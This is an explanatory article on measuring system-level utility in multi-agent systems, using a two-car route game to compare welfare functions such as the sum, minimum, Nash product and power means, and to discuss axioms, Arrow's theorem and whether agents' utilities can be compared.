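# System-level utility in multi-agent systems, and how to judge whether a cooperating system is healthy

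## What do utility, cooperation and health mean for a system of many agents?

A multi-agent system is a collection of decision-makers whose choices affect one another. Its members, or component agents, may be people, firms, computer programs or copies of an AI model. Examples include drivers on a road network, trading algorithms in a market and a team of AI agents writing one piece of software. Each agent has its own aims, and many also act for a person or organisation, called the principal, as a self-driving car does for its passenger. System-level utility is one number that rates an outcome for the system as a whole.

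System-level utility matters because agents that each work well can still form a system that works badly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will interact in use. It adds that aligning every agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals want different things.

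### From preferences to payoffs

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, a utility function is a numerical scale of how much an agent prefers each outcome, including gambles over outcomes. The gambles give the numbers their meaning. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value the agent wants to maximise. The conditions include that the agent can rank any two options, that its rankings never run in a circle, and that it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. In *Multiagent Systems*, a standard textbook, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) build the scale directly by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome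 for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst.

Utility in this sense is different from money. An agent must prefer an even chance of two million units of utility or nothing to a sure 999,999 units, because the scale is defined so that agents prefer the higher expected utility. Most people offered the same choice in dollars take the sure payment.

The scale also has no natural zero or unit. If u is a utility function for an agent, then a·u + b represents the same preferences for any constant b and any positive a, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. For a single agent, the choice of zero and unit doesn't matter.

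With two agents, each one's utility depends on what the other does. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give a small example. Two self-driving cars each choose between route A, the autobahn, and route B, the beachfront. Route A is worth 6 to a car and route B is worth 2. If both cars pick the same route, congestion costs each of them 3 on A or 2 on B. A payoff table lists the results, with car 1's utility first in each cell:

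| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Here too, the numbers represent preferences over gambles. Sharing A has a utility of 3, halfway between 0 for sharing B and 6 for having A alone, so a car is indifferent between sharing A for certain and tossing a fair coin between those two outcomes.

Car 1 does better on route A whichever route car 2 takes. If car 2 takes A, car 1 gets 3 on A and 2 on B. If car 2 takes B, car 1 gets 6 on A and 0 on B. The table is the same for car 2, so both cars take A and get 3 each, a total of 6. If they had split up, the car on A would have got 6 and the car on B would have got 2, a total of 8.

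In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The only one in this game is both cars on A. Splitting up is not an equilibrium, because the car on B could move to A and get 3 instead of 2.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. An outside observer who wants to call one outcome better than another needs a different criterion, and the most cautious one is Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome makes some agent better off and none worse off. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare the observer to someone who receives payments in two currencies without knowing the exchange rate. Ten units of the first and three of the second are better than nine and three, but many other pairs of payments can't be ranked without the exchange rate.

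In the two-car table, every cell is Pareto-optimal except the bottom right, where both cars take B. The cell with both cars on A qualifies because moving either car to B would leave that car worse off by 1. Pareto-optimality therefore gives no ground for preferring the split, even though its total is higher. (In the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is easier to judge because another cell would make both players better off.) But if the cars let a fair coin decide which of them takes B, each can expect 4, and both prefer that to a certain 3. Even without a shared coin, each could expect 3.2 if both independently took A with probability 0.8.

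### World utility and welfare functions

Preferring a total of 8 to a total of 6 means accepting that one car's gain of 3 outweighs the other's loss of 1. A rule like this, which combines the agents' utilities into one system-level utility, is called a welfare function. Sourbut and colleagues use the average, which is 4 when the cars split up and 3 when they share A. They compare both with an unattainable ideal of 6, the average if each car could have A to itself at the same time. The average falls from 6 to 4 because the cars want incompatible things, and from 4 to 3 because each car chooses for itself.

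Sums and averages are only two of the available formulas, and both are sensitive to the freedom of scale described above. Multiply all of car 1's payoffs by 10. Its preferences have not changed and it still takes A. But the total for sharing A is now 33, while the two ways of splitting up, which used to tie at 8, come to 62 with car 1 on A and 26 with car 1 on B. Sharing A now beats one of the splits. Nothing about the cars is different. Shoham and Leyton-Brown make the same point with a factor of 1,000, and it is why adding utilities requires some argument that the units match. (Shifting one car's numbers by a constant does no such damage to a sum, though it does to some other formulas.)

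A world utility, by contrast, comes from outside the system. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, use the term for an externally supplied function that rates the possible histories of a whole system. For a group of planetary exploration vehicles, it might measure the quality of the scientific data they collect. Wolpert and Tumer mainly ask which private rewards a designer should give to many learning agents so that the world utility comes out high, but they also apply the idea to systems that nobody designed. An analyst can declare the world utility of a country to be its gross domestic product averaged over time, even though the people in the economy pursue their own goals. Another analyst could choose a different measure and judge the same institutions quite differently. Wolpert and Tumer point out, for example, that trading with money will raise some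 world utilities and lower others.

A welfare function depends only on the agents' utilities, but a world utility can ignore them, so the two can rank the cars' route choices differently. If a town council wants a quiet beachfront, for example, it might define world utility as minus the number of cars on route B. Sending both cars on route A then scores 0, the best possible, and splitting them between the routes scores −1.

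A welfare function also depends on whose utilities it includes. In the two-car example, the passengers may not want what their cars are built to pursue. One car might head for the autobahn when its passenger would have preferred the scenic road, which Sourbut and colleagues call a problem of control. A problem of cooperation arises when the cars serve their passengers faithfully but still jam the same road. They prove that if every agent shares the preferences of its principal (here, the passenger) and the agents are perfectly capable, both individually and collectively, the outcome is Pareto-optimal for the principals. It need not give the principals the highest average utility, because the agents' utilities may be in different units from the principals' own and so weight the parties differently.

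### Shared goals and mixed motives

The choice of formula matters more as the agents' interests diverge. In a common-interest team, all members rank the outcomes identically, so the sum, the average or any other formula that rises with each agent's utility gives the same best outcome. In a constant-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the total is the same for every outcome and the sum can't be used to rank them. Between these extremes are mixed-motive interactions, where agents can gain together but also at one another's expense. Hammond and colleagues place the vast majority of real interactions in this group.

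Agents can have symmetric goals without wanting the same outcome. For example, two agents may each want a prize that only one can win. The two cars are in this position, since each would like A to itself. Members of a team that wins or loses together do want the same outcome, at least as far as the result goes. Identical goals are rare among people, since even teammates may care who scores the winning point. They are easier to arrange among AI agents, especially when a single principal deploys several of them on one task.

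Agents that share a goal can still fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Both models aimed to clear the way, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect failures among agents with a common goal to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. Better reasoning alone would not have prevented these failures, though, because each convention works well unless some drivers follow the other, and the models had no time to talk.

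### Cooperation and coordination

The emergency-vehicle models lacked coordination. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, distinguish this from cooperation. Coordination means managing interdependencies: who does what, in which order, and with which resources. Cooperation requires incentives that lead agents to put a common goal ahead of their own interests. For example, drivers coordinate when they settle on one side of the road, and cooperate when they keep to it even though using the other side would let them overtake.

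Researchers have never agreed on what counts as cooperation. *On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997) sets out three definitions, each offered by a different panellist at a British workshop in 1996. Franklin's was the widest. It included robots that gather pucks by driving straight until they hit something and then turning away, even though no robot intends to help another. Doran defined cooperation by what agents do. They cooperate if their actions tend to achieve a common goal that none could reach alone, or if their actions serve other agents' goals along with their own. Norman required an intention to act together. On his view, two people painting the same house, each unaware of the other, are not cooperating. Nor is a lorry driver who changes lane because his exit is coming up, even if the move looks considerate to the driver behind.

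Almost thirty years later, the vocabulary was still unsettled. *Cooperation as a Black Box* (Nandi and Eliott, 2025) collects technical papers in which cooperation means sharing information, having the same utility function, or one type of coordination among several. It describes a team of harvesting robots that seem to be working together, though each may be following a fixed path laid out to avoid the others, without adapting to any of them. Similarly, smooth traffic among self-driving cars at a four-way stop could come from preset rules or from cars that actually yield to one another. Two researchers could therefore study the same system and disagree about whether it is cooperative.

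Nandi and Eliott worry most about the next step, where an observer who has called well-coordinated agents cooperative also credits them with good values. The word "cooperation" has moral connotations, so the observer may do this even when the agents' training rewarded only a shared score. The argument is conceptual. They cite research showing that the choice of terms can bias how people judge algorithmic systems, but they do not measure how often people make this particular mistake. The mistake is still plausible, and a simple way to guard against it is to check what the agents do when their interests diverge.

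Nandi and Eliott decline to fix a definition and call for a common taxonomy. For questions about system-level utility, it is most useful to distinguish cooperation from coordination by the agents' interests, because a payoff table shows the difference. Agents cooperate when they act together for joint benefit even though their separate interests would lead them to act differently. They coordinate when they fit their actions together, whether or not their interests differ. The two cars need to do both. One has to accept 2 when it could have had 3, which is cooperation. They also have to coordinate on which one does so, because if both give way by taking B, both get 0, the worst outcome in the table.

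Cooperation in this sense is not necessarily good, because it can harm agents outside the arrangement. In Norman's own example, in Doran and colleagues, two airlines link their networks to sell tickets between Paris and Edinburgh. Both profit, but a third airline that already flies the route probably loses revenue.

### Health

Health, applied to a system of agents, is a metaphor with no agreed definition. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) reports a "System Health" score for groups of AI agents that share a resource such as a fishery. The score averages five measures of how long the resource lasts and how much, how evenly and how sustainably the agents take from it. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) weights the same five measures unequally, so the two papers could score the same group differently. In *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated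 society that starts with ten AI agents, "Population Health & Growth" means the number still alive after fifteen days and the number of newcomers. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) defines health for a single agent, as the stability of its goals and the integrity of its reasoning. A group could exhaust its shared resource while all its members stayed alive and kept their goals, so it could count as healthy under one definition and unhealthy under another.

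The term "health" is useful if it describes something that the amount of system-level utility leaves out. A high total doesn't show whether the agents share the utility fairly, whether it will last, or whether achieving it harms outsiders.

Suppose the two cars make the same trip every morning, with car 1 always on A and car 2 always on B. The total is 8, the most the roads allow, but car 1 gets 6 every day and car 2 gets 2. Taking turns would give each an average of 4 without lowering the total. Both arrangements are fragile, because on any morning the car on B can gain 1 by switching to A, which lowers the total to 6. The payoff table also omits the people who live along the beachfront, who have a car passing their homes every day under either arrangement.

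## Which formulas combine the agents' utilities into one figure?

Common welfare functions disagree about whether the two cars do better by splitting up or by sharing route A:

| Formula | Split up (6, 2) | Share A (3, 3) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 6 | Split up |
| Average | 4 | 3 | Split up |
| Product (Nash welfare) | 12 | 9 | Split up |
| Harmonic mean | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Gini-weighted average | 3 | 3 | Tie |
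| Minimum | 2 | 3 | Share A |

The table assumes that the two cars' units of utility match.

### Sum, minimum and product

The utilitarian sum, W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, counts a one-unit gain equally whichever agent receives it. It is appealing because it favours any change whose gains outweigh its losses. The average divides the sum by the number of agents, so the two rank outcomes identically when that number is fixed, but their rankings can differ when it changes. For example, a third car with a utility of 1 would raise the total of the split from 8 to 9 but lower its average from 4 to 3.

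Neither formula accounts for how utility is divided among the agents, so utilities of 8 and 0 score the same as 4 and 4. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) lists long waits for ride-hailing customers in remote areas as one unintended effect of simply adding up costs.

The minimum, W = min(u₁, …, uₙ), rates an outcome by the utility of its worst-off agent. Economists call it Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. It guards against sacrificing one agent for the rest, but it ignores every utility above the lowest, so 3 and 3 ties with 3 and 100. Leximin, a refinement, breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off agents, and so on upwards, so it ranks 3 and 100 higher. Under both rules, no gain to other agents can make up for a lower minimum, however small the drop, so 3 and 3 ranks above 2.99 and 1,000.

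Nash welfare multiplies the agents' gains over a stated zero point: W = (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)…(uₙ − dₙ), where dᵢ is agent i's utility at that point. The table uses 0, each car's payoff when both take B. The formula comes from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, where the zero point is what the parties get if talks fail. It has little to do with the Nash equilibrium. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), Elokda, Censi and colleagues argue for using it to allocate road space, electricity and other shared resources. One advantage is that rescaling an agent's utilities cannot change the ranking. If car 1's payoffs are ten times as large, the products become 120 for either split and 90 for sharing A, which is still a ratio of 4 to 3. The same rescaling changed the ranking by sum.

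The choice of zero point, however, can change which option wins. If the zero point is z for both cars, splitting up wins only if (6 − z)(2 − z) is greater than (3 − z)², which simplifies to z < 1.5. With a zero point of 1.6, sharing A wins instead.

Independence of scale also has a drawback. Suppose two drivers want the one free place in a fast lane, worth 10 to one and 1 to the other, and a lottery gives it to the keener driver with probability p. The product of their expected gains is 10p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. That would still be true if the place were worth 1,000 to the keener driver. Elokda and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, Nash welfare often leads to random allocation in one-off cases. They recommend applying it to long-run averages instead, where a driver's urgent days can count for more than their ordinary ones.

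Averaging over time also removes much of the difference between the formulas in the car example. If the cars take turns on A, each averages 4, which is better than sharing A under every formula in the table. The formulas give different answers only if the same car always ends up on B, or if someone judges each morning separately.

Engineers face the same choice when a power grid cannot take all the solar electricity its customers generate. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang et al., 2026) compares three rules for cutting back. The first minimises the total cut, which saves the most renewable energy. The second minimises the largest individual cut, which treats customers more equally. The third maximises the sum of the logarithms of the power accepted from each customer, which is equivalent to maximising the product of those amounts. This rule never rejects all of a customer's power, because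 a single zero would make the product zero.

### The power-mean family

The average, the product and the minimum belong to one family. For positive utilities, the power mean with exponent p is

W = [(u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product and so ranks outcomes in the same order as the product. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum.

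The exponent p determines how much more a small gain counts when it goes to the worse-off agent. If one agent has a utility of 6 and the other has 2, a small gain for the second agent counts 3^(1 − p) times as much as the same gain for the first. That is equal weight at p = 1, three times as much at p = 0 and nine times as much at p = −1.

Sharing A scores 3 at every exponent, because both cars get 3. Splitting up scores 4 at p = 1, about 3.46 at p = 0 and about 2.68 at p = −2. The two options tie at p = −1, the harmonic mean, where splitting up scores 2 / (1/6 + 1/2) = 3. Splitting up scores higher than sharing A only when p is above −1.

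The family makes the disagreement precise, but an observer still has to choose the exponent on other grounds. The zero point also matters, because adding a constant to everyone's utility can change the ranking at any exponent except 1.

### Inequality-adjusted sums

Another way to favour the worse off is to weight agents by rank. The generalised Gini orders the utilities from lowest to highest and gives lower utilities weights at least as large as those of higher ones. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest gives the minimum. With weight w on the worse-off car and 1 − w on the other, splitting up scores 6 − 4w, so sharing A scores higher once w exceeds ¾. The best-known version multiplies the average by one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. For two agents, this gives weights of ¾ and ¼, which explains the tie in the table, since 4 ×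 (1 − 0.25) = 3.

The formula should keep the average, because minimising inequality alone can make every agent worse off. In an example from Hall and colleagues, costs of 1 and 2 for two agents have a Gini index of 1/6, while costs of 3 and 3 have an index of 0, so minimising the index selects 3 and 3.

Most formulas fix the weights in advance. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) let the weights depend on how well off the group is, and use medical triage as their example. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 20% and 60%, and the only ventilator would multiply either chance by 1.5. Giving it to the stronger patient leads to chances of 20% and 90%, the higher total. Giving it to the weaker one leads to 30% and 60%, the higher minimum. Medical guidelines tend to prioritize the sickest patients in normal times and saving the most lives in a crisis.

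To capture this, Echenique and colleagues use W = (1 − ρ) × average + ρ × minimum, where ρ, the weight on the worst off, rises with W and in the simplest version equals it. If the cars' payoffs are divided by 6 so that they run from 0 to 1, splitting up and sharing A tie at 0.5. If all payoffs are then halved, splitting up wins by 0.29 to 0.25, because the formula gives less weight to the worst off when the group is poorer. Whether that weight should rise or fall with W is an ethical choice, and Echenique and colleagues also give axioms for the opposite pattern, in which the worst off get more priority in hard times, as when governments respond to a crisis by moving school funding towards vulnerable students.

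### What the axioms decide

Welfare economists try to narrow the choice by stating axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable ranking should meet, and working out which formulas satisfy them. Hall and colleagues start with three. The Pareto principle requires that if every agent is better off in one outcome than in another, it ranks higher. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the ranking of two outcomes depend only on the agents' utilities in those two. Continuity rules out sudden reversals caused by tiny changes in utility. If a ranking covers at least three outcomes, compares every pair, never runs in a circle and meets these axioms, there is a single formula on the agents' utilities that reproduces it. Many formulas still qualify, and further axioms separate them:

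- Anonymity requires that swapping two agents' utilities leave the ranking unchanged. It forces equal weights in the sum. It may be unwanted if one of the agents is, say, an ambulance.
- A stronger Pareto principle ranks an outcome higher if it is better for one agent and worse for none. The minimum fails this test, because it ties 3 and 3 with 3 and 100. Leximin passes but violates continuity. It ranks 3 and 3 above 2.999 and 100, however many nines follow, but below 3 and 100.
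- Separability requires that agents who fare the same in both outcomes have no influence on the ranking. The sum, the product of positive utilities and leximin all meet it.
- A preference for equality, often called the transfer principle, requires that moving utility from a better-off agent to a worse-off one improve the outcome, provided they do not change places. The sum is indifferent to such transfers, while power means with an exponent below 1 favour them.

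Rank-weighted sums fail separability. For three agents, the Gini weights are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1. If a third car gets 3 whatever the other two do, sharing A beats splitting up by 27 to 25. If the third car always gets 10 instead, splitting up wins by 38 to 34. A defender of separability would say the third car should not affect the choice, because it gets the same utility either way, but someone who cares about inequality across the whole group could reply that it should.

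For three or more agents, the stronger Pareto principle, anonymity, continuity and separability together leave only formulas of the form g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where g is the same increasing function for every agent. If the ranking must also stay the same when all utilities are multiplied by a common factor, only the power means remain, and the transfer principle then requires an exponent below 1. These standard results don't settle the case of the cars, because exponents below 1 include values on both sides of −1.

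Choosing one formula requires a further assumption, usually about which comparisons between agents are meaningful. Shilov and colleagues collect the main results, which assume the Pareto principle and independence. If only the agents' levels of utility are comparable, the formula must be the minimum utility, given a mild assumption about equity. If only their gains and losses are comparable, it must be a weighted sum. If neither is comparable, no formula satisfies the axioms. Nash welfare becomes possible if independence is loosened so that a fixed reference outcome can serve as the zero point.

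### How AI researchers choose

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) test AI models in high-stakes dilemmas and measure welfare by the sum, the minimum and the product of the players' payoffs. They had GPT-5.1 write two-player scenarios from a public catalogue of AI risks, each based on one of six standard games, with payoffs between −10 and 10. After filtering, 1,535 scenarios remained. In one, two rival defence ministers must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. In the main test, a model reads the story from each player's side separately, without seeing the payoffs, and recommends an action. Its score is the share of scenarios in which the two recommendations together produce the highest welfare.

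Scored by the sum of the agents' utilities, the 15 models, all now superseded, averaged 61%. In Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios the average was 47%, ranging from 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories lowered the score by about 11 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In a further test on six models, telling each player that a respected mediator recommended the best action raised the score by 31 points.

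The three formulas give the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios, so Cobben and colleagues mainly report the sum. The formulas disagree only in the game of Chicken, where each player can be safe or aggressive. A player does best by being aggressive towards a safe opponent (payoff T), second best when both are safe (R), third best by giving way to an aggressor (S), and worst when both are aggressive. The minimum is always highest when both are safe, because R is greater than S. The sum is highest there only if 2R is greater than T + S, which is true in 61% of the 379 Chicken scenarios. In another 33% the safe and unequal outcomes have the same sum, and in 6% the unequal outcome has the higher sum.

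The product breaks those ties in favour of mutual safety, because when two pairs of numbers have the same total, the more equal pair has the larger product. However, if the two unequal cells in the cars' payoff table swap places, the game becomes Chicken, where the sum and the product are higher for the unequal outcome but the minimum is higher for the equal one.

The formulas agree outside Chicken largely because of the choice of games and payoffs. In four of the six games, both players do better by matching choices in the right way than by any mismatch, so any formula that satisfies the Pareto principle gives the same answer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation had the highest sum in all 490 scenarios, but the game's definition does not require this. If a player gets 10 for defecting alone, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone, the sum is 10 for one-sided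 defection and only 6 for mutual cooperation.

Cobben and colleagues checked their results by redrawing the payoffs at random while keeping their order. The outcome with the highest sum changed in 67% of draws for Chicken and in none for the other games, but for the Prisoner's Dilemma they allowed only draws in which mutual cooperation kept the highest sum. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the sum is reasonable for comparing models on this benchmark. But the 90% figure is weak evidence that the formulas would agree elsewhere, particularly in games where the players' positions differ. All three formulas also count only the two players. In a scenario about two psychiatrists who can pressure patients into a drug trial, the patients matter only as far as they affect the psychiatrists' payoffs.

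The choice of formula can also affect what a model learns in training. *GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model to treat a conversation as a game between itself and the user. Before replying, the model writes out payoffs for options such as answering directly or asking for clarification. The training reward is √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. U weights answer quality at 0.5, avoiding long reasoning at 0.3 and suitable length at 0.2. L is a designer's score for the model's output, which weights quality at 0.4, length at 0.2 and the format and soundness of the game-theoretic reasoning at 0.4.

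Zhu and colleagues justify the formula with three requirements. Swapping the two sides should leave welfare unchanged, a gain to either side should raise it, and it should be zero if either side has zero. They conclude that, within the power-mean family, √(UL) uniquely balances these requirements with the needs of training. But the zero requirement rules out only positive exponents, so every power mean with a negative exponent, including the harmonic mean, also meets all three. The choice of exponent can matter, since exponents of 0 and −2 lead to opposite conclusions about the two cars.

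The zero requirement is also weak in practice, because a wrong answer scores 0 for quality but still gets a U of 0.5 if its length and speed are ideal. The training prompt replaces the formula with an instruction to choose the action with the highest sum of the two payoffs. It also allows negative payoffs, for which √(UL) can be undefined or can turn two losses into a positive score.

The experiments support √(UL) better as a training reward than as a measure of joint welfare. Zhu and colleagues compared it with rewards based on U alone, L alone and an equally weighted sum. The model trained on √(UL) had the highest √(UL) on all four tasks, by 7.2% on average, as one would expect. But adding the reported averages for U and L shows that it also had the highest sum on every task, ahead of the model trained on the sum. In mathematics, for example, its sum was 1.03, compared with 0.92 for that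 model. This is a good reason to train with √(UL), but it does not show that √(UL) is the right measure of joint welfare, because the same model also scores highest on the sum. The user ratings do not show this either. They correlate with √(UL) at 0.77, but they could correlate just as well with the sum, which also rises with U and L.

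## Can the utilities of different agents be compared?

Adding the cars' utilities assumes that their units match, and nothing in the cars' preferences settles whether they do. Other formulas rest on assumptions of their own. The table shows the effect of multiplying all of car 2's payoffs by 10, or adding 10 to each, neither of which changes its preferences:

| Car 2's payoffs | Formula | Only car 1 on A | Only car 2 on A | Both on A |
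|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sum | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| | Product | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| | Minimum | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Multiplied by 10 | Sum | 26 | 62 | 33 |
| | Product | 120 | 120 | 90 |
| | Minimum | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Increased by 10 | Sum | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| | Product | 72 | 32 | 39 |
| | Minimum | 6 | 2 | 3 |

After the multiplication, the sum gives car 2 the fast road simply because its numbers are larger. The minimum gives it to car 1, because car 2's numbers are now high even on route B. The product ranks the outcomes as before. (For the same reason, rescaling one player changes the price of anarchy when it uses sums but not when it uses products, as *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) shows.)

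Adding 10 has the opposite effect. The ranking by sum stays the same, but the ranking by product now favours car 1 and even puts sharing A above giving the road to car 2. The original product ranking returns only if the zero point for car 2 also rises by 10.

### Arrow's theorem

A claim that one agent's gain or level of utility is larger than another's is an interpersonal comparison. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that such comparisons have no meaning, a view that *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) sets against later work. He therefore asked what a group can do with rankings alone. Each person ranks the options from best to worst, and a rule turns these rankings into one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for such a rule:

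- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: the group follows any unanimous strict preference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: only people's rankings of two options affect how the group ranks that pair.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

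Arrow proved that with at least two people and three options, no rule meets all five.

Familiar rules fail in different ways. Majority voting can produce a cycle. If three people rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, never cycles but violates independence. Suppose each car gives 3 points to its favourite of the four outcomes, then 2, 1 and 0, and that sharing A and both ways of splitting up get 4 points each. Now suppose car 1 comes to prefer having both cars on B to being there alone. Car 1 still prefers having A to itself over having B to itself, and car 2's ranking hasn't changed, but the split with car 1 on B drops to 3 points while the other split keeps its 4.

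Rankings leave out how strongly each agent prefers one outcome to another, but measuring that strength does not solve the problem on its own. Hall and colleagues cite a later theorem for the case where each agent's gains and losses are measurable but not comparable across agents. In that case, the only continuous rules that satisfy the Pareto principle and independence are dictatorships. The first table suggests why. When one agent gains and another loses, a suitable multiplier can make either change look larger, so a rule that must ignore multipliers has no basis for weighing the gain against the loss.

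John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people can meaningfully compare utilities. He proved that if individual and social preferences both satisfy the conditions for expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem does not supply the weights. A weight of 1/10 on car 2 cancels the multiplication of its utility by 10, so choosing the weights already involves comparing the cars' utilities.

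### Which comparisons permit which formulas

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, extended Arrow's framework to include information about utilities and comparisons between people. In his approach, an assumption about comparability is a set of changes to the numbers that must leave the group's ranking alone. A smaller set leaves more information to use, and usually more formulas. Hall and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues apply the results to engineering:

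| Comparisons that have meaning | Changes that must not matter | Formulas permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own ranking | Any increasing transformation, different for each agent | Dictatorship only |
| Each agent's own gains and losses | A different multiplier and constant for each agent | Dictatorship, or Nash welfare if there is a benchmark outcome |
| Levels across agents | The same increasing transformation for all | The utility of the agent at a chosen rank, such as the worst off |
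| Gains and losses across agents | The same multiplier for all, but different constants | Weighted sum |
| Levels, gains and losses across agents | The same multiplier and constant for all | Average, with or without an adjustment for inequality |

In the third row, treating agents alike would by itself permit maximising the utility of the median agent, or even the best-off one. A further requirement of equity is needed to single out the minimum. The last row allows mixtures of the average and the minimum, as well as the Gini-weighted average. The harmonic mean is absent because it also requires a zero that means the same thing for every agent.

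The comparability assumption also limits what an observer can say about the result. If only gains and losses are comparable across agents, it is meaningless to say that splitting up is a third better than sharing A, because adding 10 to car 2's payoffs changes the ratio of the totals from 8/6 to 18/16. Ratios of improvements are still meaningful. Starting from both cars on B, splitting up improves the total 4/3 times as much as sharing A does, whether the totals for sharing B, splitting up and sharing A are 0, 8 and 6 or 10, 18 and 16.

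On the same road network, who gets the fast route can depend on how far we assume commuters' utilities can be compared. Shilov and colleagues describe 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters who share the last stretch of a journey, which has a fast link and a slow one. If only changes in delay are comparable, minimising the total delay doesn't determine who gets the fast link. If levels are comparable too, a planner can give it to the long-distance commuters, who have already spent time on an earlier stretch. If neither is comparable, the planner can maximise the product of everyone's improvements over uncontrolled traffic, which gives each commuter the fast link half the time.

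### Proposed common scales

Perhaps the simplest way to make utilities comparable is to give every agent the same range, with 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. This cancels both changes to car 2's payoffs. But it assumes that the difference between the worst and best outcomes matters equally to every agent, which is doubtful if one passenger would like a quicker trip and the other needs to reach a hospital.

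The range also depends on outcomes that nobody would choose. Hall and colleagues show that changing the costs of a third option can break a tie between two others. The same happens with the cars if sharing B is worth −6 to car 2 instead of 0. On the new scale, being alone on B is worth 0.67 to car 2, up from 0.33. The total becomes 1.67 with only car 1 on A and 1.33 with only car 2 there. Car 1 now gets the fast road because car 2 strongly dislikes an outcome that neither car wants.

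Another method equalises variance by subtracting each agent's mean utility over all outcomes and dividing by the standard deviation. Sourbut and colleagues use a closely related scaling to check whether a car has the same preferences as its passenger, which doesn't require comparing the welfare of different passengers. Using the method to add up welfare assumes that agents whose utilities are equally spread have equally much at stake. Suppose one agent wants exactly one of 100 outcomes, another is content with any of 50, and each is otherwise indifferent. After scaling, getting a good outcome instead of a bad one is worth about 10 units to the first agent and 2 to the second, so the first counts about five times as much only because fewer outcomes satisfy it.

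Nash welfare needs no common unit. Measuring each agent's utility from a disagreement point, which is what the agent would get without an agreement, also removes the arbitrary constants. For traffic, Shilov and colleagues suggest using the uncontrolled equilibrium as the disagreement point. Each of the two cars gets 3 there, which rules out a permanent split because the car on B would lose 1. Choosing between the two splits with a fair coin gives each car an expected gain of 1, and no other lottery between them has a higher product of expected gains.

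This method assumes that the starting point is legitimate. Suppose car 2 drives so aggressively that, without an agreement, it could expect a utility of 4 and car 1 only 1. The lottery with the highest product of gains then gives car 2 the fast road seven times out of eight, for expected utilities of 5.5 for car 2 and 2.5 for car 1. Both cars gain from the agreement, but car 2 ends up with more because of its threat.

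Money is a scale that people already use to trade. An auction gives a priority lane to whoever will pay most, which selects the most urgent trips if a dollar matters equally to everyone. If it doesn't, a rich driver going to lunch can outbid a poor one who is late for work. Elokda and colleagues attribute public resistance to road pricing partly to this worry. Toll lanes on American highways are nicknamed "Lexus lanes". Manhattan introduced a congestion charge only in 2025, 73 years after the economist William Vickrey developed the idea for New York's subway, and set the peak charge at $9, down from a proposed $15.

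Elokda and colleagues propose "karma", a scheme in which drivers bid for a priority lane with tokens that they cannot buy or sell. The system shares out the tokens it collects among all users. Using tokens today leaves fewer for later, so drivers weigh their own trips against each other. They don't have to report how urgent a trip is on a common scale, which would invite exaggeration. Someone still has to decide how many tokens each driver should have.

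With software agents, a designer may skip preferences and score what each agent produces. The outputs are then measured in the same unit, but equal amounts may differ in value. Shilov and colleagues point out that in irrigation, the benefit of a given amount of water depends on the crop, the season and the rainfall. A count of completed software tasks has the same weakness if fixing a typo counts as much as fixing a security flaw.

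### Welfare functions for engineered systems

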